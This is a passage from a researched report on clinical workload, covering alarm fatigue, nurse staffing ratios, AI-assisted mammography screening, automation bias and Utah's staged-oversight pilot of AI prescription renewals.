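| San Francisco, 2013 | 187 | 15.6 | 23.4 |
| Berlin, standard units, 2020–21 | 122 | 10.2 | 15.3 |
| Berlin, temporary COVID-19 units, 2020–21 | 151 | 12.6 | 18.9 |

*Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* (Wunderlich, Frey and colleagues, 2024) reports that temporary units in Berlin had about a quarter more alarms per bed than standard ones, and twice as many technical alarms. Two of the five staff members interviewed said that only about a third of their colleagues in the temporary units had worked in intensive care before. One doctor suspected that nobody had taught the newcomers to attach sensors properly. Inexperience can't explain the whole difference, because the patients were also very ill and staff had to remove and reattach the sensors whenever they turned someone over. If inexperience explains part of it, a hospital that fills vacancies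 with less skilled staff gets more alarms as well as fewer people who can judge them.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found similar rates outside intensive care. Over two months in 2023, monitors in three Swedish emergency departments produced between 10 and 18 alarms per nurse per hour. More than 85% of them were technical.

### How quickly nurses respond

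*Alarm fatigue* means responding more slowly, or not at all, to alarms after hearing many that needed no action. The term became widely known after a patient died at a prestigious American hospital in 2010. The monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody on the unit remembered hearing them. The evidence that alarm fatigue slows nurses in general is weaker than one might expect, though deaths like this are a good reason to take it seriously.

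The most careful measurements come from Christopher Bonafide's group at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2015), they put cameras in patients' rooms and filmed 40 patients and 36 nurses for 210 hours. They timed how long a nurse outside the room took to enter or look in after a potentially critical alarm, and compared this with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

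| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min |

On the ward, only 1% of alarms for a medical condition needed action. The median response time was 8.3 minutes after 80 or more alarms, slightly shorter than the 9.8 minutes after few alarms. The modelled times still rose with the number of alarms, because a quarter of the alarms in the group with 80 or more went unanswered for nearly an hour or longer. Some nurses may have stopped responding to a particular monitor while others carried on as usual.

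This association may not be causal. Nurses caring for a child whose monitor sounds constantly may also be on a busier shift, and the study was too small to adjust for workload.

The group's larger study, published in 2017, covered 100 children, 38 nurses and 551 hours of video, and it did adjust for other factors. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer made a difference to response time, but staffing was strongly associated with it. Nurses took 3.5 minutes to respond when they had one patient and 10.6 minutes when they had more. The extra patients may not explain the whole delay, because hospitals tend to assign a dedicated nurse to a very ill child, and any nurse would hurry to such a child.

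Nurses also took 15% longer to respond with each hour of the shift, according to McKnight's, a trade publication for long-term care. Their average response time rose from 6.1 minutes in the second hour to 14.1 in the eighth. This steady slowing differs from the vigilance decline in Mackworth's experiment, which mostly levelled off within an hour. Tiredness probably explains some of the delay, but nurses also learn during a shift which monitors keep sounding for no reason, so part of it may be good judgement.

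Other results from Philadelphia support that reading. Nurses reached patients with alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes. They took longer when relatives were in the room, presumably because a parent would call for help. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, and nurses responded to those in under a minute on average, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* A nurse who went to every alarm would make 235 trips for each actionable one, or almost four hours of walking at a minute per trip.

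The under-a-minute figure may be too reassuring. In the 2015 study, an alarm counted as actionable if staff acted on it or should have. If the later study used the same definition, a quick response could itself have helped an alarm count as actionable.

The newer evidence hasn't settled the matter. In the Swedish emergency departments, staff confirmed the most serious alarms in a median of 11 seconds and less serious ones in 132. The median for less serious alarms rose by one second for every 4.8 extra alarms an hour. This is again an association, and Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were false. Most staff they interviewed felt the whole team shared responsibility for alarms, and one doctor described colleagues leaving an alarm because they thought it was someone else's problem.

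Surveys are even less conclusive. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) found no significant difference in reported alarm fatigue between German nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, though only 70 nurses took part. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* (2026), a survey of nurses in newborn and children's intensive care, found a weak association between alarm fatigue and care left undone. Neither can show causation, because nurses answered each survey only once.

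### Alerts that predict deterioration

Newer hospital software alerts staff when it estimates that a patient will soon get worse. Many of these systems use machine learning to look for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. They could give staff hours of warning, but like heart monitors, they have difficulty with rare events.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a sepsis model from Epic, a large medical-records company, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At a setting within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, counting each patient only once. A doctor who rechecked patients at every high score would need 109 checks to find one who would develop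 sepsis within the next four hours. Epic has since revised the model, so these numbers describe the old version.

Staff do act on alerts when they find them useful. In *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (2022), Katharine Henry and colleagues studied another sepsis system, TREWS, at five American hospitals. Clinicians reviewed 89% of its alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they reviewed. A companion study by Roy Adams and colleagues found that patients died less often when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. That comparison was not randomised, and clinicians may have taken longer to confirm alerts when the case was unclear or they were busy.

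Two warning systems for general deterioration show how much an alert's effect depends on who receives it. In *A trial of a real-time alert for clinical deterioration* (2013), Thomas Bailey and colleagues sent alerts to the nurse in charge on some wards of a St. Louis hospital but not others. The system did identify patients at risk, since those it flagged were about nine times as likely to die as other patients. But flagged patients were just as likely to die or go to intensive care on wards that received the alerts as on wards that didn't.

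*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020), by Gabriel Escobar and colleagues, reports better results at 19 California hospitals run by Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. Nurses in a remote office reviewed each alert first and contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital if it seemed justified. About one alert in six was for a patient who went on to deteriorate. Among patients who reached the alert threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days where the programme was running, compared with 20.4% where it was not. The comparison is fairly convincing because Kaiser introduced the programme at different times in different hospitals, though it was not a randomised trial.

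Kaiser also set its alert threshold to limit the workload, accepting that the model would miss about half of the patients who deteriorated. At that threshold, the model produced about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, or one a week for every five, far fewer than 15 monitor alarms an hour. The remote nurses checked each alert first and passed on only those they judged worth the ward nurse's time. The evidence doesn't separate the model's effect from that of the extra nurses, so a hospital that buys only the software shouldn't expect Kaiser's results.

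A trial in London aims to test the alerts themselves. All 200 patients will wear sensors, but staff will receive alerts for only half of them, according to the protocol for the *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS)*.

### Removing unnecessary alarms

The easiest change is to adjust the alarm limits. One patient in San Francisco had a persistent irregular heartbeat and a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the default limit of 130. Nobody changed the setting, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues suggest that a limit of 150 and a silent message for the irregular heartbeat would have prevented most of them.

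The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) describes an American study in which staff adjusted the alarm limits for heart rate and breathing by 15%. Alarms that required no action fell by 43%, and the researchers saw no harm to patients. The study was not randomised, and serious deterioration is rare enough that a small study could easily miss a slight increase in harm.

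A short delay before an alarm sounds can also remove many alarms, because brief changes often correct themselves. In one 16-bed cardiac unit, Drew and colleagues counted 6,196 alarms for changes in the heart trace that can indicate a lack of blood to the heart muscle. The usual definition requires the change to last at least a minute, but 91% of the alarms were shorter. A one-minute delay would have removed these with almost no downside, though the same delay would be indefensible on an alarm for a stopped heart.

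Hospitals can also stop monitoring patients who don't need it, and the randomised evidence is about this approach. Mahant and colleagues compared continuous oxygen monitoring with periodic checks in infants recovering from bronchiolitis, a common lung infection. A commentary in Physician's Weekly concludes from the trial that periodic checks are safe for these infants and make nurses slightly more satisfied. *Sustainment of continuous pulse oximetry deimplementation* (2023) reports that six hospitals used training and regular feedback to discourage unnecessary continuous monitoring, and all six reduced it.

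The hospital alarms most like those in Japanese care homes sound when a patient gets out of bed. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (2025) randomised hospital wards that relied heavily on these alarms. Wards that used them less did no worse on falls, within a margin set in advance. The trial could not determine whether removing the alarms completely was equally safe, or whether they prevent falls at all. This leaves an important doubt about many of the alerts that a care worker alone at night receives on her phone.

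Cutting alarms also takes some staff time, because someone has to set limits for each patient and revise them as the patient's condition changes. At the Philadelphia hospital, a nurse needed a doctor's order to change the limits. In San Francisco, only a third of patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker setting switched on, although leaving it off caused false alarms. Busy units are the least likely to make these adjustments, so they may continue to have alarms that add to their workload.

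The gains may also fade. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications and found little direct evidence on patient safety or on whether improvements last. In one German programme, noise fell modestly at first, but the reduction did not hold as well at follow-up.

### Technicians who watch the screens

Many American hospitals employ technicians, or sometimes nurses, to watch heart monitors from a central room and call the ward when something looks wrong. One watcher may be responsible for 16 to 72 patients, according to Veeva's trial record *Effect of monitoring system design on response time to cardiac arrhythmias*. This wide range suggests that hospitals have no agreed limit.

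For this job, there is also something close to the caseload experiment that is missing for people who supervise software. In *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (2015), Segall, Hobbs and colleagues randomly assigned 42 technicians and nurses to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours. The heart recordings were real except for those of one simulated patient, who went into ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that kills within minutes without treatment. The more patients people watched, the longer they took to report the fibrillation. Those with 48 patients missed the 20-second target significantly more often than any other group.

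Because the researchers assigned caseloads at random, the result is causal. But this was a laboratory study with only about eight people per group, so it doesn't establish that 40 patients is a safe caseload. It is still a better basis for a limit than most reviewing jobs have.

Monitor watchers spare nurses many interruptions. *Telemetry monitor watchers reduce bedside nurses' exposure to alarms* (Palchaudhuri, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied a hospital where two watchers covered up to 96 patients. Over two months, the watchers intercepted 87% of 20,775 alerts. They had 15 seconds to stop an alert for a lethal rhythm before it went to the nurse's phone. The two watchers cost about $800 a day, or roughly $12 per monitored patient. The hospital needed few highly trained people, but keeping two watchers on duty day and night takes about 15 employees, each working 1,200 hours a year.

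Whether watchers save lives is less clear. Relias Media's *Are Dedicated Monitor Watchers Necessary?* summarises an older study of a 26-bed unit, which found no significant difference in deaths between nine months with a watcher and nine months without. A study that small could miss a real benefit. The Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized cardiac telemetry monitoring slashes alarm fatigue, saves lives* describes a central unit that monitored 99,048 patients in 13 months and sent 410,534 notifications to the wards. The published study behind it reported 122 cardiac arrests in that period and 126 in the 13 months before. The clinic also restricted which patients doctors could put on a monitor, so the study suggests that a hospital can monitor fewer people without more arrests, but it gives weaker support to the headline's claim that central monitoring saves lives.

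A watcher who notices a problem also needs someone at the bedside who is free to act on it. *What Happened on Telemetry?* (Sandau and Funk, 2019) discusses a 78-year-old woman with dementia and a severe infection. A technician in another part of the hospital saw her heart slowing and phoned the ward. Her nurse was busy with another patient, so the ward put him on hold, and he watched the trace go flat while he waited. When he called again, nobody answered. Her nurse found her without a pulse, and she died.

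*Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time* (Segall, Joines and colleagues, 2022) used simulations in working hospitals and found that responses were slower when nurses felt busier and faster when the monitoring station was on the ward. Both findings are associations, and other differences between the wards could explain them.

Hospitals now use a similar arrangement to prevent falls, in which technicians watch patients on video. The review *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention* (2026) reports that each technician watched between 6 and 15 patients. Hospitals often gave staff shortages as a reason for adopting the system, and some moved existing bedside observers into the new role. None of the reviewed studies reported a net increase in staff.

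### Laws that limit patients per nurse

California has enforced minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in hospitals since 2004. A nurse may have at most two patients in intensive care, four on a unit with heart monitors and five on a general medical or surgical ward. The ratios apply at all times, so someone must cover each nurse's breaks.

Hospitals mostly found the nurses they needed to meet California's mandated nurse-to-patient ratios. Matthew McHugh and colleagues showed in *Contradicting fears, California's nurse-to-patient mandate did not reduce the skill level of the nursing workforce in hospitals* (2011) that employers hired more registered nurses rather than cheaper substitutes. Hiring them was expensive. Barbara Mark and colleagues estimated that nurses' pay grew by as much as 12 percentage points more in California's cities than in cities elsewhere. Hospital managers also told Joanne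 Spetz and colleagues that they struggled to meet the ratios during nurses' breaks. California could attract nurses from other states and countries, but that doesn't help when every employer is recruiting from the same shrinking group.

The evidence on whether minimum nurse staffing ratios help patients is mixed. In *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (2010), Linda Aiken and colleagues compared California with New Jersey and Pennsylvania, which had no such ratios. They estimated that with California's staffing, New Jersey would have had 14% fewer deaths after surgery and Pennsylvania 11% fewer. These estimates rest on an association across hospitals that differ in many other ways. In *The effect of a hospital nurse staffing mandate on patient health outcomes* (2012), Andrew Cook and colleagues studied California hospitals that had to add nurses because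 of the law, and found no clear improvement in pressure ulcers or in deaths from treatable complications.

A later study from Queensland, Australia, is more encouraging. From 2016, the state required selected public hospitals to have one nurse for every four patients by day and one for every seven at night. In *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation* (2021), McHugh and colleagues compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 others before and after the change. The odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with ratios and didn't fall in the others. The researchers estimated that the change required 167 extra full-time nurses, and that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what those nurses cost. The hospitals were not chosen at random, but a before-and-after comparison with a control group is stronger evidence than Aiken's data from a single point in time.

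A ratio also treats all patients alike. Cerela-Boltunova and Millere (2026), in *A Six-Month Observational Study of Nursing Workload*, scored nurses' work in 14 Latvian intensive care units and found that an average patient needed 15.7 hours of nursing a day. At that rate, one nurse can care for about 1.5 patients, so California's limit of two patients per nurse would be too high for these units. A stricter law wouldn't fix Latvia's chronic shortage of nurses.

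### Fewer alarms compared with more nurses

Cutting alarms by a given percentage reduces each nurse's load more than increasing staff by the same percentage. If the San Francisco units cut all audible alarms by 43%, the reduction in the study of wider limits, a nurse with two patients would get 8.9 alarms an hour instead of 15.6. Reaching the same figure by hiring alone would take 75% more nurses. The example is optimistic because that study changed only two kinds of limit, but even a 20% cut in alarms would reduce each nurse's load as much as 25% more staff.

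A hospital that can't recruit should therefore start by cutting alarms, particularly since the best trials found no harm from removing some of them. This may not make nurses respond faster, because the larger of the Philadelphia studies found that response times depended on staffing and not on earlier unnecessary alarms. No trial has shown that cutting alarms helps nurses get sooner to the patients who need them. The main reasons to do it are that it saves time and lets patients sleep more.

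Nurses also do far more than answer alarms, which is probably why the ratio studies found effects on deaths and alarm studies have not. In the San Francisco example, a manager could cut alarms by 43%, give each nurse a third patient and accurately report that alarms per nurse had fallen from 15.6 an hour to 13.3. But each nurse would have three patients to wash, medicate and assess instead of two, and would more often be in another room when a true alarm sounded.

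## Checking the output of medical AI

An unnecessary alarm makes a nurse walk to the bedside, and AI that comments on a doctor's work can take up time similarly. Hospitals use AI to mark suspicious areas on scans, write up appointments and draft replies to patients. The AI adds work when a doctor still does the original job and also checks the AI's version. It reduces work when hospitals use it to decide which scans need one reader instead of two, or none. Drafts could add or reduce work, because they replace writing with checking, which saves time only if the checking is quicker.

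### One mammogram in four designs

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, a breast X-ray of a woman without symptoms. Suppose that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, or one every 72 seconds, and that looking at an AI system's marks adds 10 seconds per scan. The system also gives every scan a risk score from 1 to 10, and a tenth of scans get each score.

One woman's scan scores 3. Without AI, two radiologists spend a total of 2 minutes and 24 seconds reading it. If the clinic gives both of them an AI second opinion, the total rises to 2 minutes and 44 seconds. If the software chooses the number of readers, one radiologist reads the scan in 1 minute and 22 seconds. If the clinic trusts the software to clear low-risk scans, nobody looks at it.

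| Design | Scan that scores 3 | Scan that scores 10 | Average over all scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers, no AI | 2 min 24 s | 2 min 24 s | 2 min 24 s |
| Two readers, both with AI marks | 2 min 44 s | 2 min 44 s | 2 min 44 s |
| One reader for scores 1–9, two for 10 | 1 min 22 s | 2 min 44 s | 1 min 30 s |
| No reader for scores 1–7, two for 8–10 | 0 | 2 min 44 s | 49 s |

Twenty extra seconds per scan for a second opinion adds up to about 560 hours over 100,000 scans. That may be a good use of time if the marks help radiologists find more cancers, but a hospital that can't fill its posts still has to find those hours. The savings also depend on how many radiologists already read each scan. American hospitals usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so the design with one reader for most scans would save them nothing.

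British hospitals already have some experience of the second-opinion design. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, 58% of radiology departments used AI to help interpret images. Of those, 13% said it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and the rest saw no change. One radiologist complained that AI slowed down reports on stroke scans because it took time to check the AI's output and explain in the report why it was wrong. These responses are impressions rather than timings, and some departments had only just installed the software, but the results give little support to the idea that a second opinion relieves a staff shortage.

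### Radiologists and scans in Britain and Japan

The UK had the equivalent of 4,396 full-time consultant radiologists in permanent posts at the end of 2025. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that the country needs another 2,313, a shortfall of 32%, and expects this to reach 40% by 2030. The College represents radiologists, so it has an interest in a high estimate, but its growth figures are harder to dispute. Over five years, the number of complex scans such as CT and MRI grew by 5.9% a year and the consultant workforce by 3.9%. At those rates, the time available per complex scan would fall by about 17% in ten years. The gap was wider in the latest year, when complex scans grew by 9% in England and the consultant workforce grew by 4.3% across the UK.

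Britain's shortage of radiologists has little to do with a shrinking workforce. Eleven doctors applied for every first-year training post in radiology in 2025, yet 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze that year. Hospitals spent £362 million on outside companies, overtime and temporary staff to get scans read, which the Royal College of Radiologists calculates would have paid for more than 3,000 consultants. Outsourcing can also create more checking. The College reports that 90% of radiology leaders worried that their own teams needed to recheck outsourced reports.

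Japan has far fewer radiologists per person than the UK. Japan's government counted about 7,100 in its 2020 survey of doctors, including those who give radiotherapy, or 5.6 per 100,000 people. The UK has 10.3 per 100,000, counting trainees. Japan also has more CT scanners per person than any other OECD country, and Yasuo Nakajima and colleagues found in *Radiologist supply and workload* (2008) that Japanese radiologists had the heaviest workload among the countries they compared. In many Japanese hospitals, the doctor who ordered a scan reads it without a radiologist, so waiting lists don't show the full shortage.

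Even so, the number of Japanese radiologists grew by about 2% a year between 2016 and 2020, while the working-age population fell. Radiology is therefore more like the insurer with fast-growing claims than like a care home, and a tool that cuts the number of readings could help considerably.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence for such a tool comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Sweden also has a shortage of breast radiologists, according to Lund University.

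Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported the screening results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (61,248 compared with 109,692). They found 29% more cancers with AI (338 compared with 262), and the share of false alarms was almost the same. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) gives the same percentages for workload and detection.

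Finding more cancers at screening isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Missed cancers are a better test. Doctors call a cancer an interval cancer if it comes to light between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one, after screening failed to detect it. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported these results:

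| Result | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial doesn't establish a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, though news reports such as one from ecancer described the result that way. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, but its confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a large fall to a modest rise. The researchers aimed to rule out a rise of more than 20%, and they did. The difference in sensitivity is statistically clearer, though finding harmless cancers would also raise sensitivity.

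For a staffing question, ruling out a large rise is enough. Radiologists did 44% less reading, and the women were probably no worse off. This is unusually good evidence, although it comes from one country and one AI product, in a programme that already had two skilled readers per scan.

MASAI counted readings rather than time. At 50 readings an hour, the AI group saved about 970 hours, less than the 1,200 hours a year assumed earlier for one person's reviewing. England screens about two million women a year, and the same cut there would free roughly 31 full-time readers, equal to a little over 1% of the UK's shortfall of radiologists. A similar result for CT and MRI scans would matter far more, because they take much longer to read than screening mammograms and account for most of the growth in work.

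### Scans that nobody reads

In MASAI, at least one radiologist looked at every woman's scan. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested an AI design in Córdoba, Spain, in which no radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the others with AI support (*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening*, 2026). The scans of about 31,000 women went through both this design and the usual double reading, so no woman depended on the software alone. The AI design cut the reading workload by 64% and detected 15% more cancers, but it also led to somewhat more women being called back for tests.

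Nora Eisemann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a much larger German study of 463,094 women, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). Radiologists who used AI found 17.6% more cancers than those who didn't. The software labelled 57% of the scans as normal, and the researchers calculated that detection would still have been about 17% higher than without AI if nobody had read those scans. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

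Neither paper reported interval cancers, so the evidence for leaving scans unread is less complete than MASAI's. Even if the practice increased the total number of cancers found, some women could be worse off. A hypothetical programme might take a million scans a year and leave 700,000 unread. If one unread scan in 5,000 showed a cancer that a radiologist would have spotted, 140 women a year would go undiagnosed at screening. If the programme also found 15% more cancers overall, on a base of 6,000, it would still find 900 more a year. That seems better for women as a group, but the 140 are not the women who benefited, and a health service would have to be ready to explain the decision to them.

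### Doctors who follow a wrong suggestion

A design with one reader relies on that reader to notice when the AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the categories themselves, and 12 were wrong.

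| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists, a group of only five, got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in a clinic, because the suggestions were wrong much more often than a good screening system's would be, and the radiologists knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

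The results fit with MASAI better than they first appear to. MASAI measured radiologists and software together, so its figures already include the effect of any automation bias, and the combination still did well. But if the software gets worse, for example after an update or a change of X-ray machine, a radiologist who has learned to agree with it may be slow to notice, and in most cases there is no longer a second radiologist.

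Doctors seem to miss errors in written drafts just as easily. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Joshua Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies to patients. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. The doctors let about two-thirds of the errors through, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited.

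The study had no comparison group of doctors writing their own replies, and tired doctors also make mistakes when they write replies themselves. But the doctors in the study sent the errors even though they met most of the conditions for meaningful oversight. They had the expertise to spot the errors, full authority to rewrite the message, and nobody hurrying them to the next real patient.

### Time saved by drafts

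AI-drafted messages haven't saved much time so far. Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues studied doctors at a California health system in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024). Doctors with access to drafts spent 22% longer reading messages and wrote replies 18% longer, but the time they spent replying did not change significantly. A 2024 Stanford study by Patricia Garcia and colleagues also found no change in reply time, though clinicians reported feeling less burdened. Drafts may make the job more pleasant even if they don't make it faster, which could help hospitals keep their staff.

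Software that listens to an appointment and writes the note does a little better. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two such products or to neither. One product cut the time spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group, or just under half a minute on a five-minute note. The other cut it by 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

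AI-drafted X-ray reports have produced the largest measured time saving in this area. Jonathan Huang and colleagues found in *Efficiency and Clinical Quality of AI-Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025) that radiologists at an American hospital group took 160 seconds per report with a draft and 189 without. Other radiologists who reviewed a sample saw no loss of quality. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists census found that only 11% of departments use AI to draft reports. Of those, 24% say it has reduced their workload, the highest share for any use of AI in the census.

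These timings include only the checking the doctors chose to do. If the doctors in Biro's inbox study are typical, that was not enough to catch most errors. Another 30 seconds of careful reading per item would eliminate the time saved on a five-minute note and on the X-ray reports, so a hospital that plans around those savings is relying on its doctors to keep reading quickly.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

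Some programmes begin with a doctor checking every decision and reduce the checking in stages. In Utah, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions since January 2026. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers the software's questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The software compares the answers with guidelines and a database of past prescriptions. It then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

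State and federal law technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it won't intervene. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026):

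| Stage | Which renewals doctors check | When they check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All renewals for the first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy gets the prescription |
| 2 | All renewals for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| 3 | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of cases the AI passed to doctors | Afterwards |

Doctors are in the loop only in the first stage, though published accounts disagree about the details. Medical Economics (2026) and IT Brief UK describe 250 checks for each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in the second stage. The agreement lists nine classes of drug, so 250 checks in each would make 2,250, whereas 250 patients in total might include only a handful on blood thinners.

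A rule of thumb from statistics shows how much such checks can establish. If doctors check n cases and find no serious errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below

3 ÷ n

If 250 cases show no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. With 1,250 such cases, it could still be as high as 0.24%, or 240 errors. Sampling in the third stage is even slower at finding rare problems. If the AI made one serious error a month and doctors checked 5–10% of renewals, they would find one every 10 to 20 months on average, so a pharmacist or an injured patient would probably notice a problem first.

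The results so far cover five months of the first stage. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. After a second doctor reviewed that 9%, the share of recommended renewals that at least one doctor considered appropriate rose to 97%, Fierce Healthcare reports. Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to a doctor.

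These figures are respectable for a new system, but the doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the doctors would have had trouble noticing. The state has started an independent review. After about three months, the state's AI office wrote on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

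Based on the same figures, the third stage could cut the number of cases doctors handle by roughly two-thirds. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would approve 720 and pass 280 to doctors, who would also check 36 to 72 of the approvals, for a total of 316 to 352 cases. Most of these would reach doctors because of the AI's caution. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That would save more time, but the system working alone would then differ from the one doctors had checked.

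The pilot has not saved any of this time yet, because it was still in its first stage after seven months. Meanwhile, Utah allowed a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric drugs, again with doctors checking the first 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that there were four pilots by October 2026. That month the state also created a way for AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

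### When the alternative is a long wait or no care

Supporters of letting AI act alone argue that it should be compared with the care patients get now, which is often much less than a careful doctor's review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes this case in detail. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Doctors who cover for colleagues often approve prescription renewals from a queue with little individual review. A Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. Researchers have linked failure to take prescribed medicines to about 125,000 American deaths a year.

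The argument has good experimental support in eye care. Diabetes can damage the retina, and many young patients never get the yearly eye examination they need. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Risa Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone offered the AI examination completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist. The World Health Organization has accepted similar reasoning since 2021, when it advised that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening. Many places with high rates of the disease have no radiologist.

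Doctors' organisations mostly reject the comparison for prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately, warning that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board had learned of the pilot only after it launched. The American College of Physicians added that a renewal request can be a chance to spot a worsening illness. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) correctly replied to the board that a doctor was still reviewing every refill, but this doesn't address what happens in the later stages.

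In its memorandum, the state office concedes to critics that a patient's full record matters most in long-term illness, and that the AI doesn't have that record. It recommends encouraging but not requiring patients to share their records or have a free video visit. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the office also proposed taking flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, off the list and requiring patients on certain blood thinners to see a doctor after about 90 days. An earlier expert review had left those drugs on the list, so the board members' concerns seem to have improved the pilot.

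The figure of 125,000 deaths is also weaker support than it looks, because it is an association and people skip medicines for many reasons. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, including cost. The pilot is open to people who already have a doctor, too. A renewal in minutes may greatly help a patient who has no doctor, but a patient who uses the app to skip a check-up may end up worse off. According to the memorandum, nobody knows which kind of patient the service attracts.

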